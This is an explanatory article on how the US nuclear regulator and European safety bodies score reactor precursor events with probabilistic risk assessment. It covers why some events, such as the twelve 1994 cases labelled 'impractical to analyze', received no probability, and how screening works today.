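# Precursor events that cannot be given a probability: how regulators and operators handle them

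## What a precursor event is, and why some cannot be given a probability

A precursor event is an event or condition that could have led to an accident if further failures had followed. Examples are a backup pump that has been broken for months without anyone noticing, and a power cut that a plant got through with one fewer emergency generator than it should have had. *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982), the first large study of such events at US nuclear reactors, defined them as important elements in a chain of events that could end in damage to the reactor core. *Technical Safety Assessment Guide Event Review and Precursor Analysis* (2013), from ETSON, the network of European technical safety organisations, adds that the event could have been severe if plant conditions, staff actions or the extent of the equipment failure had been slightly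 different.

Industries with few accidents study precursors because they can't learn much from the accidents alone. US reactors had one accident with severe core damage between 1969 and 1979, and the preface to Minarick and Kukielka's report raised the question of whether that one case could show if such accidents happened every 4 years or every 100. Operators filed about 19,400 event reports over the same period, and the two analysts found 169 precursors among them. This far larger sample gives more evidence about which safeguards fail, how often, and which ones fail together.

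Safety bodies usually rank precursors by how close each one came to an accident, expressed as a probability. An unquantified event is a possible precursor without a usable probability because the analysis would cost too much, the uncertainty is too great, or the available models cannot represent what happened.

### How the reactor programme began

Precursor scoring grew out of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a method that maps the paths to an accident and multiplies the probabilities along each path. The first PRA of commercial reactors was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400). Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) with misgivings about the study, especially its executive summary. According to the NRC, it responded in July 1977 by setting up a review group chaired by H. W. Lewis.

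In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) found the method of WASH-1400 sound but its execution inadequate. They could not tell whether the study's probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that it understated its error bands. They disagreed about whether the study had missed an important path to an accident, and some had "a nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. They recommended examining precursors, as they appeared, with the kind of analysis used in WASH-1400, subject to peer review.

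On 28 March 1979, Unit 2 at Three Mile Island lost its main feedwater (the water that carries heat away from the reactor) and a relief valve stuck open. The operators cut back the emergency water supply, and nobody shut off the valve in time to save the core. The accident had a precursor at the Davis-Besse plant on 24 September 1977. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1980), a panel that advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a comparable sequence unfolded there until the operators shut off the stuck valve.

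Work on what became the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program started at Oak Ridge National Laboratory on 15 June 1979. It was already under way when an NRC inquiry into the Three Mile Island accident called for systematic, industry-wide evaluation of operating experience in January 1980. According to Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, the pressing questions after the accident were how probable a repeat was and how close other events had come to core damage, and this pushed the programme towards scoring individual events after the fact. It might otherwise have ranked kinds of precursor by how often they occurred. The programme still reports every year, and NRC published the *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in June 2026.

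### How an event gets its score

Suppose a plant with two safeguards loses its main feedwater once in five years on average, a frequency of 0.2 per year. This is the initiating event, the disturbance that triggers the safeguards. Backup pumps should then take over, and they fail once in 200 demands (0.005). If they fail, an emergency cooling system should start, and it fails once in 500 demands (0.002). If both fail, the core is damaged. An event tree is a diagram of these branches, and the probability of each path is the product of the numbers along it.

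| Path after the loss of feedwater | Both safeguards in normal order | Backup pumps found failed |
|---|---|---|
| Backup pumps work | 0.995 | 0 |
| Pumps fail, emergency cooling works | 0.00499 | 0.998 |
| Both fail, core damage | 0.00001 (10^-5) | 0.002 (2×10^-3) |

Now suppose the plant loses feedwater and the pumps do not start, but emergency cooling works and no harm follows. The analyst treats the loss of feedwater and the pump failure as given, and applies the usual failure rate to emergency cooling even though it worked. The result, 2×10^-3, is the conditional core damage probability (CCDP), the estimated chance of core damage given the event that occurred.

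The case is different if an engineer finds the pumps broken on an ordinary day, with no loss of feedwater. The danger then lay in what might have happened while they were out of order. The measure for this is the increase in core damage probability (ΔCDP), the probability added by a fault over the time it lasted. For small numbers it comes to

ΔCDP = frequency of the initiating event × duration of the fault × (chance of damage with the fault − chance without it).

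If the pumps were broken for six months, this is 0.2 × 0.5 × (0.002 − 0.00001), or about 2×10^-4. If they were broken for half a day, it is about 5×10^-7.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) defines a precursor as a fault with a ΔCDP of 10^-6 (one in a million) or more. At 10^-4 the fault is an important precursor, and at 10^-3 it is a significant one, which the agency must report to Congress. The two upper thresholds also apply to CCDP. If a reactor trips (shuts down automatically or by hand) with equipment already degraded, the analysts should calculate both measures and use the higher. ETSON gives the same three values as common practice. In the invented plant, the broken pumps would therefore be an important precursor if they stayed broken for six months, but not a precursor if they were broken for only half a day.

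For initiating events, the NRC often sets the lowest threshold above 10^-6. It takes the plant's own CCDP for an unrecovered loss of feedwater and for an unrecovered loss of the condenser that normally removes heat, and uses the larger of the two if it exceeds 10^-6. This is meant to exclude ordinary shutdowns in which all the safety equipment worked, but it also excludes some unusual events. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in March 2024 that tripped the reactor and cut off part of its outside power. The event does not count as a precursor because its CCDP was 6×10^-6, below Waterford's threshold of 1.8×10^-5.

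Few events reach the top of the scale. One at Catawba 2 in 1996 did, and the NRC put it at 2×10^-3. Transformer faults during a storm cut off outside power, and a breaker that failed to close kept one emergency generator from feeding its circuits for nearly two and a half hours.

### Why an estimate fails

An estimate can fail at several points. Each factor in these products needs a source, and multiplying them gives the right answer only if the model includes the path that mattered and accounts for any links between failures.

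The analyst may lack facts about the event. Analysts work from licensee event reports (LERs), which US reactor operators must file after certain events, and the foreword to Minarick and Kukielka's report called the accuracy and completeness of LERs "somewhat questionable". Operators do not usually file an LER when only one of a system's several trains (parallel, interchangeable lines of equipment) fails, so an analyst can miss a second fault that overlapped with the first. The NRC also uses risk assessments to decide how large an inspection to send. It expects these assessments within several days of the event, and analysts often have to revise the assumptions once the inspectors report.

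Sometimes it is clear what happened but not how badly the equipment was damaged. Suppose that the invented plant's pumps had a cracked shaft instead of a broken one. If the pumps would have run anyway, the crack added no risk. If the shaft would have broken when they started, the plant had no backup pumps for six months. The ΔCDP could be anywhere from zero to 2×10^-4, and only a test or an engineering study can narrow that range. An event tree has branches only for "works" and "fails", so someone must first estimate how likely a crack, a leak or a pocket of air was to make the equipment fail.

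In other cases no model covers the mechanism. Most of the NRC's plant models leave out fires and floods inside the plant, so for those events the analyst makes a qualitative or partly quantitative judgement from whatever other studies exist. Three fellows of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had the same problem when they tried to place the Three Mile Island and Davis-Besse events on the event trees of WASH-1400. They called the results "meaningless". The trees followed another manufacturer's design and had no branch for a relief valve that opened in every loss of feedwater and might then stick, so the fellows had to draw a new tree. Sattison concludes more generally that a noteworthy event with no place on the model may be a sign that the model is inadequate.

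Human causes are even harder to put into numbers, and the fellows' calculation shows why. They started from 3 losses of feedwater per reactor per year and a 3-in-100 chance that the relief valve would stick, which gives 0.09. They multiplied this by 0.5 because plants kept the valve blocked off about half the time. They put the chance that one person under stress would wrongly cut the emergency water at 0.3, then cubed it to get 0.027 because they assumed three people were in the control room. The last factor depended on whether the crew then isolated the valve. The Davis-Besse crew did, so the fellows multiplied by 0.999 and got 1.2×10^-3 per reactor-year for the whole sequence. For Three Mile Island, where the crew did not, they multiplied by 0.125 and got 1.5×10^-4.

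The weak point is cubing 0.3, which assumes that three people could each catch the mistake independently. The fellows noted that in practice the shift supervisor decides, so the real number lies somewhere between one and three. With one, the factor is 0.3 instead of 0.027, eleven times larger. They were also unsure whether cutting the water was an operator's error, since the written procedure called for it. Using the WASH-1400 method, analysts at Électricité de France would have put the Three Mile Island accident at about 3×10^-7, but when they allowed for operator errors that connected the failures, they got as much as 6×10^-3, twenty thousand times higher. Lewis and colleagues thought that WASH-1400 also overstated some risks, because its method could not account for people who improvise well in an emergency, as the staff at Browns Ferry had done during a cable fire. Organisational causes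 are even harder to quantify. Poor supervision or careless maintenance planning has no branch of its own in an event tree, and it raises many failure rates at once by amounts that nobody has measured.

A failure rate also requires a count of exposure, meaning the occasions on which the failure could have happened. In the early ASP work, Sattison writes, analysts divided the number of failures they saw by the estimated number of demands on the equipment from tests and real events. Three failures in 300 demands give a rate of one in a hundred, but the rate can't be calculated if the number of demands is unknown. The duration of a fault can be uncertain too. A generator that fails its monthly test may have been broken since just after the previous test or only since that morning, and ΔCDP rises in proportion to that time. Even what should count as an occasion is somewhat uncertain. The Advisory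 Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned that the probability of a past sequence is "ill-defined" because it depends on the set of sequences to which the analyst assigns it. CCDP avoids part of this difficulty by taking the event as given, but the analyst still chooses which details to hold fixed.

The last reason, lack of staff time, is unrelated to the event itself. In the mid-1980s the ASP Program had fallen behind, so it skipped the events of 1982 and 1983 to catch up with newer ones. Analysts began on the skipped years in 1994 and finished in 1997. Two full years of reactor operation therefore had no scores for over a decade, although the events could be analysed. In 1998 the NRC's commissioners told the research office, which was taking over the programme, not to spend "scarce resources" on incidents that are not risk significant. This is sensible, but it assumes that staff can identify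 those incidents with little work.

### When a wide estimate is still usable

An event can be given a probability even when the estimate is very uncertain. The 1982 report put the frequency of severe core damage at between 1.7×10^-3 and 4.5×10^-3 per reactor-year. According to its preface, this might be too low by a factor of 2 to 3 or too high by a factor of 10 to 100. With that much uncertainty, the estimate probably could not show that real plants were doing worse than WASH-1400 had predicted. The report was still able to rank its 169 precursors, because an error that shifts every score by the same factor does not change their order.

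A practical test of an estimate is whether every value in its range leads to the same decision. Suppose that an event in the invented plant scores between 2×10^-5 and 2×10^-3. Every value in this hundredfold range makes the event a precursor, though it remains unclear whether the event was also important or significant. A range like the French one for Three Mile Island, if it belonged to an event score, would stretch from below the lowest threshold to above the highest. An analyst could still report a value from the middle, but it wouldn't help readers judge how seriously to take the event, so for practical purposes the event would have no estimate.

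Lewis and colleagues had made a similar distinction in 1978. They wanted the NRC to keep using the method where only bounds were available, as long as it stated the results properly. Where the data were inadequate, they advised the NRC to state the limits of knowledge "without pressure to quantify (other than bounding) that which is unquantifiable". They followed this advice themselves when they reviewed WASH-1400's claim that its result was accurate to within a factor of 5. They thought 5 was too small but declined to supply a different number in the time they had.

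### What a safety body can do without a score

The simplest response is to drop the event. An organisation may do so for a stated reason. For example, the NRC's procedure lets an analyst close a case if a calculation is "not readily feasible" and other considerations show that the risk was minimal. An organisation may also drop an event because nobody got round to analysing it. Either way, the event adds nothing to a count of precursors or a sum of their risk, just as if it had been harmless.

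Listing the event without a score lets readers see that it happened and that somebody thought it might matter, but not how much. The ASP Program did this for some years with a class of events it called "impractical to analyze".

A bounding analysis is a simple calculation that uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions to show that a risk is below a limit. For the cracked shaft, the analyst assumes that the pumps would certainly have failed and that the crack was there for the longest time the records allow. If that time is half a day, the risk is at most 5×10^-7 and the analyst can close the case without knowing how bad the crack was. If it is six months, the risk is at most 2×10^-4, but the true figure could still be close to zero. A bounding analysis can therefore show that an event's risk was below the limit, but not that it was above it. The method also needs a model that contains the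 mechanism, so it is little help with an unmodelled fire or a failure of management.

An organisation can instead judge the event by criteria written down beforehand. ETSON recommends a review of this kind alongside the probabilistic one. The reviewers ask what the actual consequences were, whether the event would have been worse under reasonable and credible alternative conditions, and which barriers (technical or human safeguards between an event and an accident) were still in place. The depth of the investigation should also depend on whether something similar has happened before and whether the pattern is unique, complex or poorly understood. None of these questions requires a probability, and the last one directs more attention to the events that a PRA handles badly. However, answers such as "two barriers left" cannot be added up over a year to plot a trend in risk.

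Experts can still score such an event by judgement, which gives it a number or at least a grade. European aviation uses a matrix to do this for every occurrence that reaches the authorities. Lewis and colleagues also accepted subjective probabilities in reactor studies, if the people who supplied them had enough expertise to make them credible. They criticised WASH-1400 because readers often could not tell which of its figures came from experiment, which from a model and which from opinion.

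The remaining option is to treat the event as serious until someone shows that it isn't. On 20 November 2023, a routine ultrasonic check at Dresden 2 found air in the discharge pipe of a high-pressure emergency cooling system. The operators did not know whether the system would have worked. They immediately declared it inoperable, vented the pipe and had the system back in service about 38 minutes after the discovery. A contractor later calculated that the air would not have stopped the system from working, the operator withdrew its event report, and Hunter concluded in a review for the NRC that the event was not a precursor. Caution was easy at Dresden because the repair took minutes and the calculation was feasible, but it is much harder when the only way to find out is to shut a plant down and inspect it.

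## Reactor events the US regulator called "impractical to analyze"

Minarick and Kukielka's 1982 study became the first of a series. Oak Ridge National Laboratory prepared most of the later volumes for the NRC. Each volume listed the precursors from a year or more with their scores, and by the early 1990s each also had an appendix of unscored events that the analysts considered potentially significant but "impractical to analyze". For 1994, the analysts described each of these events, briefly explained why they had not calculated a probability, and reprinted the operators' reports.

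### What the label meant

Belles, Cletcher and colleagues (1995), who wrote the volume on 1994, classed an event as "impractical to analyze" if they lacked information about it or could not reasonably model it, given the detail of the available models and the programme's resources. Most of the events involved a degraded component where it was unclear how far the damage had gone or how the plant would have responded to it.

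The analysts decided early in the process whether an event was impractical to analyse. Engineers first read the reports that a computer search or the NRC had picked out, and rejected events that fitted a fixed list of minor cases, such as the failure of one component with a working spare. The analysts next asked whether they could reasonably analyse each remaining event with models based on PRA. If they could, they reviewed it in detail and scored it; otherwise, they put it in the impractical class. Copinger and colleagues (1993), in the volume on 1992, confirm that nobody performed a probabilistic analysis of the impractical events. "Potentially significant" therefore meant only that the engineers could not rule the event out. Its true score might have been close to zero or higher than any other that year.

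Copinger and colleagues explain that they did not use a bounding analysis for such events because the analyst would have had to assume that the affected equipment was out of action for a whole year. For the cracked pump shaft in the invented plant, this would double the six-month limit to about 4×10^-4 and make the crack an important precursor, even if the pumps would have run well. For many real events, the assumption would have indicated "a very significant condition", which neither the operators' reports nor the programme's own limited engineering checks supported. A fair estimate would have taken far more work than the programme could pay for.

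Fires and floods needed especially detailed analysis. Copinger and colleagues mention cables that did not meet fire-protection rules and flood barriers that did not work. To judge either, an analyst needed to know the plant's layout and preferably had an existing fire or flood study to start from. In the volume on 1991, Minarick, Cletcher and colleagues (1992) acknowledge that "programmatic constraints" sometimes dictated which events the reviewers dropped altogether.

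### The count for 1994

The 1994 volume gives the number of events at each stage.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Licensee event reports in the database | 1,374 |
| Reports that the computer search selected for engineers to read | 586 |
| Events that the NRC added from its own screening | 36 |
| Events that the engineers thought potentially significant | 58 |
| Of the 58: rejected after detailed review | 23 |
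| Of the 58: impractical to analyse | 12 |
| Of the 58: containment-related | 1 |
| Of the 58: "interesting" | 9 |
| Of the 58: significant | 13 |

In 1994, "significant" covered every event that ended up in the list of precursors, a looser meaning than in the NRC's present scale, where it requires a score of at least 10^-3. The analysts combined five of the 13 significant events into one precursor and scored the other eight separately, giving nine precursors at 11 reactors. There were almost as many impractical events as significant ones, and more than there were precursors.

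The single containment-related event had no score for a different reason. Containment is the set of structures and systems that keep radioactive material inside the plant after an accident. At Millstone 2, an engineer found that a fan could draw air out of the building around the containment and send it up the exhaust stack without passing it through charcoal filters. After a major accident, the release could have exceeded federal dose limits. Belles and colleagues didn't count the event as a precursor because the programme measured the chance of core damage, and this fault mattered only after the core was damaged. The programme had no containment models, so it recorded such events without scoring them.

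The "interesting" class was for events that were not precursors but showed unusual ways to lose core cooling. At Salem 1 in April 1994, marsh grass clogged the cooling-water intake and the operators began to reduce power. The reactor then tripped, and emergency injection started twice. Water filled the pressurizer, the vessel that normally holds a cushion of steam to control the reactor's pressure, and its relief valves operated more than 300 times.

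The border between "interesting" and "impractical" was not very clear. At Oconee 1, staff realised in July 1994 that they had taken a water tank out of service in 1985 and 1990 while the lake that cooled the plant was low. If outside power had failed at those times, an important cooling-water system might have lost its supply. The analysts did not score this event because they would have had to model the plant as it was in those two years, and they could not readily find out how long the system had been vulnerable. Modelling problems and lack of information were the two grounds for calling an event impractical, yet the analysts classed Oconee as "interesting". The total of twelve impractical events therefore probably understates how many events went unscored because they were hard to analyse.

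### What the twelve events were

At Waterford 3, a repair removed the evidence analysts needed to judge how serious a problem had been. During a refuelling outage in March 1994, staff tested one of two heat exchangers that cool the water for safety equipment. The water should leave at no more than 115°F (46°C) in an accident, but the test results implied 117.2°F (47°C). An inspection found deposits and microbial growth in both heat exchangers, and staff cleaned both with chemicals without first testing the second one. Nobody could then find out how badly the second one had been fouled, or whether the two together would have given the plant enough cooling.

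The event at Pilgrim exposed a weakness in the evidence used to estimate failure rates. The plant had a pump, driven by a steam turbine, that could feed the reactor if it lost its normal water supply. In August 1994, the turbine's speed began to fluctuate about 15 minutes into a test, and oil sprayed from a bearing cover. Air was getting into the lubricating oil. The staff changed the oil and several parts, but the air returned each time after 15 to 20 minutes of running. They eventually solved the problem by lowering the oil pressure.

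The fault seems to have been part of the design and gone unnoticed for more than 20 years. Earlier tests and real demands had usually lasted less than 15 minutes, typically at lower speeds. Accident models were based on the pump running for much longer, and nobody had data on when it would fail. A failure rate calculated from the short tests would not have reflected the fault. The fault at Pilgrim was repaired, and the NRC warned other plants in an information notice that also described a similar case at Sequoyah 1, even though the Pilgrim event had no score.

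In April 1994, inspectors at Dresden 3 and Quad Cities 1 found cracks running all the way round a weld in the core shroud, the steel cylinder that surrounds the core and directs water through it. The deepest crack at Dresden 3 went 0.84 inches (2.1 cm) into steel two inches (5 cm) thick. An earthquake might have extended such a crack right through the shroud, but nobody had studied that kind of failure well enough to work out its probability, so the analysts could not estimate how much the cracks mattered. Cracks in shroud welds had also been reported at other reactors in the United States and abroad, and the NRC had already issued notices about them.

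The Palisades event was impractical to analyze because of the amount of work involved. In May 1994, staff found signs, adhesive labels and tape inside the containment that might come loose in an accident. This debris could block the screens of the sump, the low point from which emergency pumps draw water for reuse. Staff removed about 100 square feet (9 m²) of labelling, leaving less than 10 square feet (1 m²) in places they could not reach, and tightened the rules on what could be used in the building. An engineering analysis showed how close to the sump a sign or piece of tape had to be for the water to draw it in, and staff completely cleared the areas within that distance.

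This analysis showed that the sump would work after the clean-up, but not how likely a blockage had been before, which Belles and colleagues could not calculate within the programme's resources. An operator mainly needs to know whether the plant is safe to run now, while precursor analysts need to know how close it came to an accident. The operator's question is often easier to answer, because staff can remove the hazard instead of measuring it.

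The other eight events had a similar mix of problems.

| Plant | What was wrong | What the analysts did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Haddam Neck | A flood slightly above ground level could have kept staff from cleaning strainers on the cooling-water pumps | The chance of the flood, how fast the flow would fall, and what staff could do |
| Oyster Creek | Mussel shells clogged heat exchangers served by the emergency cooling water | How much worse the clogging would have become, and the effect of the lower flow |
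| Dresden 2 and 3 | Drain valves on the steam supply to an emergency pump had been backwards since construction | How much water would collect, and how badly it would damage the turbine |
| Dresden 2 | Electrical protection was too sensitive for new motors on the shutdown cooling pumps | The chance that it would stop one or more pumps by mistake |
| Palisades | Safety circuits lacked the required separation from ordinary ones in 12 places | The chance that a fault would start in an ordinary circuit and spread |
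| Vermont Yankee | A backup cooling system could not do its job in hot weather | The chance that it would fail for this reason |
| Zion 1 | One fire could have disabled an emergency generator and two pumps | The chance of the fire, how it would develop, and what staff could do |
| Byron 1 and 2 | Staff had at times removed plates that shielded important valves from steam and flooding | How often steam or water would reach the valves, and whether they would still work |

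Some of these events were probably harmless. The pump turbines at Dresden had worked on earlier demands despite the backward valves, and the fault would most likely have shortened the life of the turbine blades. Changing a procedure alone could solve the shortage of cooling at Vermont Yankee. Other events could have disabled several safeguards at once, as at Zion, where guards had been watching the area continuously for fires since 1992. A reader who saw only the count of twelve impractical events could not tell these cases apart.

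### Wolf Creek: uncertain, but scored

The event with the highest score of 1994 was also very uncertain. At 4 a.m. on 17 September, the Wolf Creek plant had been shut down for about 28 hours and staff were preparing to refuel it. An operator went to open a valve by hand as part of work on a cooling system. About three feet away, an electrician was working on another valve and asked the control room to close and reopen it for a test. Neither man realised that the two valves should not be open together. When both were open, water flowed from the reactor's cooling system directly into a storage tank.

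The operator at the valve heard loud rushing and hammering noises and called the control room. A relief supervisor who happened to be there worked out where the water was going, and the crew closed one of the valves about 66 seconds after the leak began. By then the reactor had lost about 9,200 gallons (35,000 litres).

Within about three minutes, the water could have dropped to the level of the main cooling pipes. Steam would then have entered the line that carried water from the tank to the emergency pumps, and could have disabled the pumps when they were needed to replace the lost water. If nobody had stopped the leak, the core could have been uncovered in as little as 30 minutes.

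Belles and colleagues drew a small event tree for this accident and used three failure probabilities:

- The crew fails to stop the leak in the first 3 minutes: 0.06.
- Having failed, the crew also fails to stop it in the next 27 minutes: 0.05.
- The crew stops the leak in those 27 minutes, but the one remaining cooling method fails: 0.0007.

The remaining method was reflux cooling, in which water boils in the core, condenses in the steam generator tubes, and drains back. The tree then has four paths.

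| Path | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Crew stops the leak within 3 minutes | 1 − 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Crew stops it later, reflux cooling works | 0.06 × 0.95 × 0.9993 | 0.057 |
| Crew stops it later, reflux cooling fails: core damage | 0.06 × 0.95 × 0.0007 | 0.00004 |
| Crew does not stop it in time: core damage | 0.06 × 0.05 | 0.003 |

The two paths to core damage add up to about 0.003, or 3×10^-3. Almost all of it comes from the crew failing twice.

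The figure for reflux cooling was weak because it covered only the chance that the equipment would break. Nobody had shown that the method would cool the core reliably in these conditions, and the analysts did not try to put a probability on that doubt. Instead, they calculated the failure probability that would double the score, which was about 0.05. With that value, the third path, in which the crew misses the first three minutes, stops the leak late and loses reflux cooling, has a probability of 0.06 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.00285. This is nearly the same as the probability of the fourth path, in which the crew misses the first three minutes and never stops the leak, and the total rises to about 0.006.

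Extending the same calculation gives a score of 0.06 if reflux cooling were certain to fail, because every failure in the first three minutes would end in core damage, and 0.003 if it were certain to work. Uncertainty about reflux cooling could therefore change the score by a factor of 20, but it could not move Wolf Creek out of the top category on the NRC's present scale.

The figures for the crew are more doubtful. The analysts took 0.06 from a published method that relates the chance of an error to the time available. They set the typical response time at about 60 seconds because this crew had needed 66, so the calculation rested on one crew's performance on one night. They also assumed a rule-based response without hesitation, although no procedure covered the situation. A crew without the relief supervisor might have taken longer. However, the analysts also assumed that all the emergency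 pumps would be lost once steam filled the shared line, which they thought probably made their estimate too high.

An error in the crew figures could change the event's category. If the chance of missing the first three minutes were 0.01 instead of 0.06, the score would be about 5×10^-4, which is "important" but not "significant" on the NRC's present scale. The event would fall below the 10^-6 threshold for a precursor only if the estimate were about 3,000 times too high. The score was good enough to show that Wolf Creek was a precursor, and probably the most serious one of the year, but it did not measure the danger precisely.

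### Why Wolf Creek got a score and the twelve did not

The analysts could assess the Wolf Creek leak largely because it had actually happened, so they only had to work out what might have followed. For the cracked shrouds or the unprotected cable at Zion, they would first have had to estimate the chance of an earthquake or a fire, and then its effect on the damaged or exposed equipment. At Wolf Creek they also knew which valves were open, how fast the water was leaving and what the crew had done.

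The Wolf Creek event fit the usual models no better than some of the twelve events did. The programme's standard event trees covered reactor trips, losses of outside power and leaks from small or ruptured pipes and tubes, so the analysts had to draw a special tree for it. They could do this because the possible accident was short and had few branches.

They also had help from work done by others. Westinghouse had calculated how quickly the water level would fall and what would happen to the pumps, the NRC had sent inspectors, and its office for operating data had written a separate study. An alarming event is more likely to attract this kind of work than labels on a wall are. Whether an event could be analysed therefore depended partly on how much attention it had already received, which is awkward for a programme meant to find dangers that others have overlooked.

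Analysts could sometimes score partial damage too. At Haddam Neck in February 1994, tests showed that two relief valves could open only about halfway because workers had fitted some parts wrongly during an earlier repair. Tests also found a power breaker that sometimes failed to close. Belles and colleagues assumed that from July 1993 until the tests, the valves could not do their emergency job and the breaker would not close. The resulting score was 1.4×10^-4, the second-highest of the year. The programme refused to make the same kind of pessimistic assumption for clogged heat exchangers. It was easier to defend at Haddam Neck because the tests had shown real failures and the repair records gave a likely starting date.

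A reactor trip at River Bend in September 1994 left several water supplies unavailable, and the analysts were unsure whether staff could have restored the main feedwater sooner. They assumed that staff could not, which gave a score of 1.8×10^-5. With the usual allowance for recovery, the score fell to 8×10^-6. Either score made the event a precursor, so the analysts did not have to settle the question.

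From 1992, the programme sent its preliminary analyses to the plants concerned, and some operators pointed out equipment or procedures that the models had left out. For 1994, these corrections lowered the scores of some events from just above 10^-6 to below it. The formal review covered precursor analyses, so it gave operators no chance to supply facts that might have made it practical to score an event already classed as impractical.

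### How the class emptied

The "impractical to analyze" class seems to have been empty by 1998. Belles, Cletcher and colleagues (2000) kept a section and an appendix for such events in the volume on that year, but included tables only for the containment-related and "interesting" events, not for impractical ones. They counted nine precursors, the same number as in 1994.

What had changed is less clear, though better models are one possible reason. The programme introduced more plant-specific models for the events of 1994 and revised them for 1998, which should have made it easier to represent particular pumps, valves and power supplies. But the first version was already in use when the analysts set the twelve events aside, and operators had been commenting on draft analyses since 1992. Better models also would not have revealed the condition of an untested heat exchanger at Waterford, or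 the chance that an earthquake would break a cracked shroud.

The reviewers may instead have rejected more events at the first step. Their grounds for rejection included structural degradation, errors in qualifying equipment for harsh conditions, and design errors found by reanalysis. Read strictly, these would have removed the cracked shrouds, the exposed valves at Byron and the flood problem at Haddam Neck, respectively, before anyone asked whether a model could analyse them. The commissioners' 1998 instruction to save scarce resources gave the programme a reason to be stricter. If reviewers therefore rejected doubtful events, the impractical class could have emptied without anyone learning how to score such events.

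## How the US reactor programme screens events now, and what omissions do to its trend

The NRC's 2024 procedure no longer has a class for events that are "impractical to analyze". The programme classifies every event report it receives as either a precursor or below the threshold.

### From event report to score

Idaho National Laboratory, a contractor to the NRC, reads the operators' reports first. According to the NRC, its reviewers keep a report if it meets at least one of five criteria:

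- The reactor tripped and there was a complication, such as a loss of power to a safety circuit.
- The reactor tripped because of a known starting point for accidents, such as a loss of outside power or a leak of coolant.
- At least one train of a listed safety system, such as the emergency generators, could not do its job.
- The reviewers judge from experience that the event could have led to core damage.
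- The operator put the CCDP or ΔCDP at 10^-6 or more.

About 85% of reports meet none of these criteria, and the programme drops them. An NRC analyst reviews the rest and may close a case with a bounding analysis or on one of four qualitative grounds. The first is that the equipment was degraded but could still work. The second is that equipment was out of service for less time than the plant's operating rules allow. The third is that a reactor trip was too mild to reach the plant's own threshold. The fourth is that a calculation is not "readily feasible" but other considerations show that the risk was minimal.

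Any event that remains after this review gets a detailed analysis. The analyst alters the NRC's model of the plant to match what happened, calculates a first score, and then considers what the crew could have repaired or replaced in time. A second analyst and the branch chief check every case that passed the first screening, including those the first analyst closed early.

Hunter gives the results for 2024.

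| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Licensee event reports | 165 |
| Reports dropped at the first screening | 141 |
| Reports passed to analysts | 24 |
| Of the 24: reports that analysts then dropped | 16 |
| Of the 24: reports that led to precursors | 8 |
| Precursors from those 8 reports | 9 |
| Precursors from an inspection, with no event report | 1 |

Eight reports produced nine precursors because a generator fault at Susquehanna counted once for each of the plant's two reactors.

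For seven of the 16 dropped reports, the decision rests on a calculated risk, or at least on a calculation showing that the risk was below the threshold. Another five describe faults in cooling and injection equipment at South Texas. Analysts had evaluated these once, and then evaluated them again together with a faulty relief valve at Unit 1. The valve's case has a preliminary score of 3×10^-6, which makes it a precursor. The South Texas faults are a good reason to evaluate a plant's problems together, because faults that overlap in time can matter more than each would alone.

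The remaining four reports have no number. One covers the air pocket at Dresden. At Hatch 2, a false signal shut off a high-pressure emergency cooling system for about four hours, and the analyst did no calculation because the outage was so short. At Cooper, a cooling-water pump leaked oil. At Watts Bar 2, an operator closed the wrong valve while the other train was out for maintenance, leaving the plant without either train for four minutes. Inspectors used screening questions to place the Cooper and Watts Bar faults in the lowest risk category.

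### When an analyst can neither calculate the risk nor show that it is small

An analyst can close a case for lack of a readily feasible calculation only by also showing that the risk was minimal. Otherwise the case goes on to detailed analysis, which is the kind of work that was not readily feasible.

This makes some sense, because a detailed analysis has more time and resources. The analyst can wait for an engineering study, develop a new method or add a missing hazard to the model. However, the NRC doesn't say what to do if the detailed analysis still fails. The analyst would then have to publish a very uncertain score or take a more generous view of what counts as minimal risk. In 1994 the same event could have gone into an appendix with an explanation.

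On paper, the 2024 procedure is stricter than earlier guidance about events that are hard to analyse. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program and Operating Experience (OpE) Program*, a staff assessment that followed an internal review in March 2017, describes the guidance of that time. Analysts could drop an event if a calculation was "not practicable" with the NRC's plant models, or if the effort was out of proportion to what they expected to learn. Neither ground required them to show that the risk was small.

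The cracked core shrouds of 1994 are a useful test of the current procedure. The shroud is not one of the listed safety systems, and the cracks did not trip a reactor, so the report would probably pass the first screening only if a reviewer judged from experience that it mattered. An analyst would then struggle to show that the risk was minimal, and the case would go to detailed analysis. The analyst would have more information than in 1994, because the NRC finished adding earthquakes to all its plant models in December 2017. The model would give the chance of an earthquake and its effect on other equipment, but not the chance that the earthquake would drive a crack right through the shroud.

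Analysts dropped 16 reports in 2024, and the stated reason was never that a calculation was infeasible. If the programme lost any difficult events that year, it more likely lost them among the 141 reports at the first screening, for which Hunter's appendix gives no individual reasons. The NRC staff assessment mentions one check on this stage, a yearly review of at least 10% of the previous year's reports. A 10% sample has only about a one-in-ten chance of including any particular report, so it is more likely to catch a mistake a reviewer makes repeatedly than one made once.

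### Fires, floods and sabotage

Most of the NRC's plant models leave out internal fires and floods, so the analyst looks for information about them in the operator's applications to change its licence, the operator's own PRA, and studies of external hazards that operators completed in the mid-1990s. The analyst uses this information to judge whether the missing hazards would probably lift the total above the threshold, and the NRC does not expect an exact figure.

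At Calvert Cliffs 1 in July 2024, staff found that a failed transformer would have disconnected an emergency generator just as it took up its load. The fault had lasted nine days and the plant's rules allowed 14, so the analyst could drop it without calculating its risk. Hunter reports a calculation anyway, which gave 1×10^-7. It covered equipment failures, high winds and earthquakes but not fires or floods, which Hunter did not expect to add any new insight. His judgement is probably safe, because fires and floods would have had to add nine times the risk of the included hazards combined to make the fault a precursor.

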